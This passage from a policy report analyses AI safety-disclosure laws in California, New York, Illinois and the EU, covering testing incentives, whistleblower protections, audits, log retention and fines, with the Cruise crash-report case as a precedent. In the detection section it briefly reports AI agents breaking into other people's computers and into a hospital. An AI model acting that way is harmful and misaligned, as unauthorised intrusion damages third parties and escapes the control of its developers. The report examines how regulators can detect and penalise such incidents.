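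If a law only required developers to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, they could easily comply by running a weak test. *Test Design*, an economics paper, concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate markets where sellers choose what information to provide, and that a higher standard for passing can make buyers better informed.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, propose more specifically that developers test models for dangerous capabilities before adding safeguards, and then test whether the safeguards work. At the time, most companies reported results from only one of these tests. An inspector could easily check that both sets of results exist, though judging their quality would take expertise.

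Outside auditors could supply that expertise, but *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) warns of a conflict of interest if developers choose them. Weil would instead require liability insurance, which puts the insurer's own money at risk if it misjudges a model. In the worked example, charging 3 more to insure an untested model would have the same effect as the expected fine. The insurer would still need staff who could recognise a weak test.

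A developer gains much less by staying ignorant when someone else can also do the testing. The lead-paint law gives homebuyers ten days to arrange their own inspection, and the proposed American AI Security Act would have the NSA test models before release.

### Safe harbours for what a test finds

A safe harbour lowers *D* by removing some of the legal consequences of disclosure. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. If legal exposure made up half of the disclosure cost of 40, removing it would cut the cost of testing from 14 to 10, and the developer would test again. They also suggest penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would stop a company from claiming protection for a half-true report.

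A safe harbour that is too broad lowers *A* as well. Suppose it also cut what the developer would pay for an unfixed flaw from 60 to 30. Not testing would then cost only 6, and the developer would stop testing even though its reports were protected.

*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a broader protection that the policy writer Dean Ball has proposed. Developers could opt in to certification by government-licensed private bodies, and in return would be shielded from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This would remove part of *A*, so the scheme would encourage testing only if certification required it.

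Aviation protects people who report near misses, and American environmental law offers companies a similar but narrower protection. The Environmental Protection Agency can waive the part of a penalty based on the violation's seriousness if a company finds the violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and violations that caused serious harm don't qualify.

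An AI law could use similar conditions. It could protect a developer that found a flaw through its own testing, reported it within a set number of days and fixed it by a deadline. Victims could still sue over any harm. Dated test logs and reports would show whether the developer qualified.

### Confidential reports

Confidentiality lowers *D* by reducing bad press and lost sales. This could matter most for tests of safeguards, since Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to disclose results showing that their safeguards are inadequate.

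*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much the public should learn when outside evaluators work inside a company. Publishing nothing may make developers more willing to host evaluators, but outsiders then can't judge the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix the problems it found. Announcing only that a review took place doesn't help much, because readers don't learn the result. Another option is to let the developer correct factual errors and request redactions within a set time, while the evaluators keep editorial control.

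Confidential reporting to a regulator avoids some of these drawbacks if the regulator can order a fix. But a developer might still prefer not to know about a flaw that could lead to a fine. Confidentiality also reduces the reward for good results, because customers don't see them. A law could keep detailed results confidential and still let the developer publish a verified summary.

### Which laws require testing as well as disclosure?

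| Regime | Must developers evaluate their models? | Who chooses the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk in the way their own frameworks describe | The developer |
| Illinois | Similar, with independent audits from 2028 | The developer, though an auditor could notice that a promised test is missing |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
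| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with requirements for elicitation and validity | The developer, within those requirements |
| South Korea | Operators above the threshold must identify and assess risks and submit the results | Largely the operator |
| Japan | No enforceable duty | The developer |

Developers have the least to gain from not testing in the EU, because the law there requires evaluation directly and the Code sets standards for it. In California and New York, the gap in the duty to disclose is widest for internal use, because a developer that made no assessment does not have to give the state a summary.

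Legislators could narrow that gap by requiring developers to assess internal use at least once a quarter and to list any planned tests they didn't run, with their reasons. Dahm and colleagues note that clinical trial registries reveal when a firm has decided to look for information. This list would similarly reveal when a developer has decided not to run a planned test.

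## How is a failure to share detected and punished?

A developer that doesn't disclose a skipped test or an incident usually holds the only evidence that there was something to report. Regulators of self-driving cars faced this problem in 2023, when a company reported a crash on time but left out the worst part. The case shows how an omission can be discovered and which penalties affect a company.

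### Cruise's incomplete crash report

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes. If a crash put someone in hospital, the company had one day to file a first report and ten days to update it.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging.

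The taxi's cameras had recorded everything, so NHTSA could compare the written reports with the full video once it had the footage. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued Cruise's permits, said that Cruise showed it footage ending at the first stop, and that it heard about the rest from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day.

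| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

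In an agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which General Motors could easily afford. Losing the permits did Cruise and General Motors far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, though the crash itself and the cost of the business also contributed.

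An AI regulator would start with less evidence than NHTSA had in the Cruise case. The Cruise crash happened on a public street and left a victim, so NHTSA knew there was probably a video to ask for. Only the developer's staff would witness a near miss inside a training run. The state AI acts also don't license developers, so regulators have no permit to suspend. The federal crime in the Cruise case involves records meant to influence a federal matter, so it might not cover a false report to a California state office.

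### Who might notice

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Findings that never left the company | They risk their jobs |
| Victims | Intrusions and damage in their own systems | They may not know that an AI model was responsible |
| Journalists and outside researchers | Traces on the open web, contradictions in public statements | They can't demand records |
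| Outside evaluators | A result missing from the published summary | Confidentiality agreements; they test only what the developer gives them |
| Auditors | Differences between written procedures and practice | The developer hires them, and they come once a year |
| Regulators' document requests | Anything the developer wrote down | Officials need to know what to ask for |
| Preserved logs | What a model did, and when staff found out | They contain only what the developer chose to record and keep |

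Victims and outside researchers uncovered several of the break-ins of 2026, but only because the agents had accessed other people's computers. When a finding stays inside the company, an employee is often the only realistic source.

Outsiders also can't look up whether a developer has reported an incident, because the states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. A victim who suspects a developer stayed silent would have to ask the state office, which might not answer. A developer at least has a reason to tell its own staff when it has filed a report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees who know about the report won't send the attorney general a needless complaint.

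Officials may not know which companies the law binds. As of January 2026, the institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained a model above SB 53's compute threshold, and only OpenAI as publicly known to be a large frontier developer. Registration should make covered companies easier to identify in New York and Illinois. Illinois must publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, so a competitor or journalist could notice if one is missing.

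### Whistleblowers in California

One of California's two protections for AI whistleblowers is the state's general whistleblower statute, which lets any employee, whatever their job, report a violation of the law, including SB 53. An engineer can tell a government agency if she has reasonable cause to believe that her company hid a critical safety incident, made a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, or broke a commitment in its framework.

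The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but only for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

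An employee who sues over retaliation has some advantages. She must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

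Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, the company's officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused, see the disclosures and responses. This would make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

### Is the Californian protection too narrow?

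Earlier drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared unfair use of the protections and exposure of trade secrets.

Leaving out contractors is the most serious weakness. Developers often hire them to attack models and evaluate their safety, so they may be the first to see an alarming result. The Institute for Law & AI says that companies providing evaluations get no protection from retaliation either, even for helping a government investigation. A testing firm that reports its client could lose the contract.

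The threshold for catastrophic risk is also very high. A covered employee who reasonably expects a model to kill 49 people in one incident may have no protection for reporting that danger, unless it also involves a violation of the law. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that having to show such a large and foreseeable harm will deter people with reasonable concerns. She notes that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or damages, which other whistleblower laws usually provide.

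SB 53 expressly protects covered employees who report a danger, so a comparison table in the Public Press goes too far in stating that the act gives no protection before harm occurs. If a developer breaks a duty to share, the general statute protects every employee who reports the breach. The gap in protection is widest for findings that the developer had no duty to report.

The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, so the employee's own lawsuit is the bigger threat. An employee may use the internal channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. If her concern was honest but poorly founded, she may have no claim if the company works out who she is and retaliates.

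Going to the press has no explicit protection, even in an emergency. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act wouldn't change that, but it would cover contractors and former employees and would have no threshold of deaths or damage.

### Illinois, New York and the EU

Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower section and added its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It left out California's rules on the burden of proof and on court orders, so employees there depend more on the state's general law. Illinois also seems to have made a drafting mistake. The act exempts from disclosure employee reports made "under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, though an employee might not want to rely on that.

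New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but workers there may be better protected under the state's general whistleblower law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that law covers contractors as well as employees. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and harm to a single person can be enough.

In 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. A law-firm summary on Mondaq lists the laws she could use, including the state's data-security statute and the federal computer-crime statute. Both are already in force, so an engineer who learns that an agent has broken into a New York hospital can report it before the RAISE Act takes effect.

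In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office receives reports through an online tool.

But as Kodama and Chen explain, the directive's protection applies to people whose contracts are under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco would have to rely on Californian law and on the Code of Practice, whose signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. A signatory that broke this promise would be accountable to the AI Office, which can't reinstate the researcher.

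### What an auditor in Illinois will see

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It is entitled to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

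The audit under Illinois SB 315 covers only the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit doesn't cover it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the act. An auditor might still come across an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but the act doesn't require the auditor to tell the state.

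The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer keep its redactions. The developer must retain the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so investigators could still seek it in a lawsuit.

Cooley warns developers that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in court, and suggests they review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers secret. That may be good advice for a client, but it could make audits less useful, because if lawyers supervise the most sensitive work, a developer may claim that the auditor's most damaging notes are privileged.

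California's 2026 auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, started as bills in 2025. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers that opted in some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them. Neither version required developers to hire an auditor. The bills could have improved the quality of audits, but a developer with something to hide could have declined to commission one.

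Congress is considering a wider requirement. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it supported parts of the bill.

### Logs as proof

When a developer is accused of withholding a safety finding, logs can establish what the model did and when an employee opened the relevant file. The time of opening matters wherever the reporting deadline depends on when the developer learned of the problem. Cruise's omission was easy to prove because the recording still existed.

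American developers have a general duty to preserve documents once they reasonably expect an investigation or lawsuit. This duty often starts too late, because a developer is unlikely to expect an investigation of an incident that no outsider knows about. A company that routinely deletes its agents' logs after 30 days could lose the evidence without breaking any rule.

SB 53 requires developers to keep the passages they redact from published documents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention this duty. It lists failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making false or misleading statements, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. The state could argue that a redacted document isn't "compliant" once the unredacted original is gone, but a legislature could easily remove the doubt by adding the duty to the list.

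The EU Code's five-year rule for incident documentation is better, but legislators could go further and name the logs a developer must keep from the start, such as every command an agent runs on an outside system. An investigator could then penalise a developer for a missing log without proving what it contained. The law could also make developers deposit a cryptographic hash of each day's logs with an outside body, so that later edits could be detected. The hashes would not expose any trade secrets, but they couldn't stop an engineer from switching off the logging before a risky experiment.

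### Fines and revenue

| Regime | Maximum fine | Who can be fined | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | Large frontier developers | Attorney general |
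| EU AI Act | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any developer of a general-purpose model | European Commission |

New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or for putting false information in it. A large developer that ignored Illinois's filing rule for a year would owe $365,000 plus any unpaid fees. Private citizens can't sue under either state's act, as National Law Review and Davis Wright Tremaine note.

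A fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold for large developers, and 0.005% for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The EU could fine the second company up to $600 million.

A developer that hid an incident, denied it in public and broke its own framework might face three fines of $1 million in California, one for each failure. The act has no rule on whether each further day of silence counts as a new violation, and a court might be reluctant to multiply a fine without clearer wording.

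SB 53's fines don't apply to smaller frontier developers, so the attorney general would need another law to penalise one that hid an incident. SB 53 states that its duties don't limit remedies under existing law, and California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A small developer would argue that the legislature deliberately exempted it from fines. Even if the state won, the penalty would be tiny, but a court could also order the company to report the incident.

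### How likely must detection be?

As in the earlier example about testing, let *D* be what disclosing a finding costs the developer. If it stays silent and nobody finds out, it saves the whole amount. If someone does find out, it suffers *D* anyway, plus a fine *F* and any other consequences *L*, such as a suspension. With *p* as the probability of detection, a developer that cares only about money will report if

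*D* < *p*(*D* + *F* + *L*), or *p* > *D* / (*D* + *F* + *L*).

The table applies this to a company with $20 billion in revenue and assumes it always gets the maximum fine. The higher value of *D*, $40 million, also comes from the earlier example. The suspension and its cost are invented.

| If the company is caught | Detection needed when silence saves $0.5 million | Detection needed when silence saves $40 million |
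|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | 33% | 98% |
| $3 million fine | 14% | 93% |
| $1 million fine and a suspension that costs $200 million | 0.2% | 17% |
| $600 million fine | 0.1% | 6% |

The American fines can therefore deter a company from hiding a minor embarrassment, but they hardly affect its decision about whether to hide a serious one. If the state caught one in ten developers that stayed silent, the fine and other consequences would have to reach $360 million before it made financial sense to report a problem that would cost the developer $40 million.

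Better detection would not make up for such a low cap. With a fine of $1 million, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% wouldn't change a developer's decision about whether to share the $40 million problem. With a maximum fine of $100 million, the same increase would change the decision, because sharing would be less expensive than concealing once the developer expected a chance of detection above about 29%.

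The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because *L* is rarely zero. Customers may leave a company they catch hiding something, staff may resign, and a victim's lawyers would use the concealment against it. But these losses depend on publicity, so they are smallest when the state deals with the matter quietly.

Regulators also seldom impose the maximum. SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. The expected fine is therefore lower than in the table, especially for a first offence.

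### Enforcement up to December 2026

Little public information has been available about California's enforcement of SB 53. The attorney general has not said whether he is investigating the complaint that OpenAI broke its own framework, and his November lawsuit against the company relies on state laws other than SB 53.

The EU has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August, and the Commission has begun with binding requests for information. These are a sensible first step, since a developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying duty. Each request therefore creates a duty to share information with a named recipient by a deadline, even if the original duty was vague.

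New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The state's financial regulator, which runs the act's new office, has opened a filing portal and made internal-risk summaries due 30 days after each quarter ends. A late summary will be easy to spot, but the new unit will find it much harder to catch a developer that files on time and leaves something out, as Cruise did.

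It is too early to call any of these authorities lax. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and NHTSA took about a year to penalize Cruise even though the evidence was on video. But patience isn't always justified, since the law on clinical trial results went more than a decade without a fine.

From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must send the legislature and governor an annual, anonymized report on the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed. Even a count of those reports would show whether employees are using SB 53's protections.
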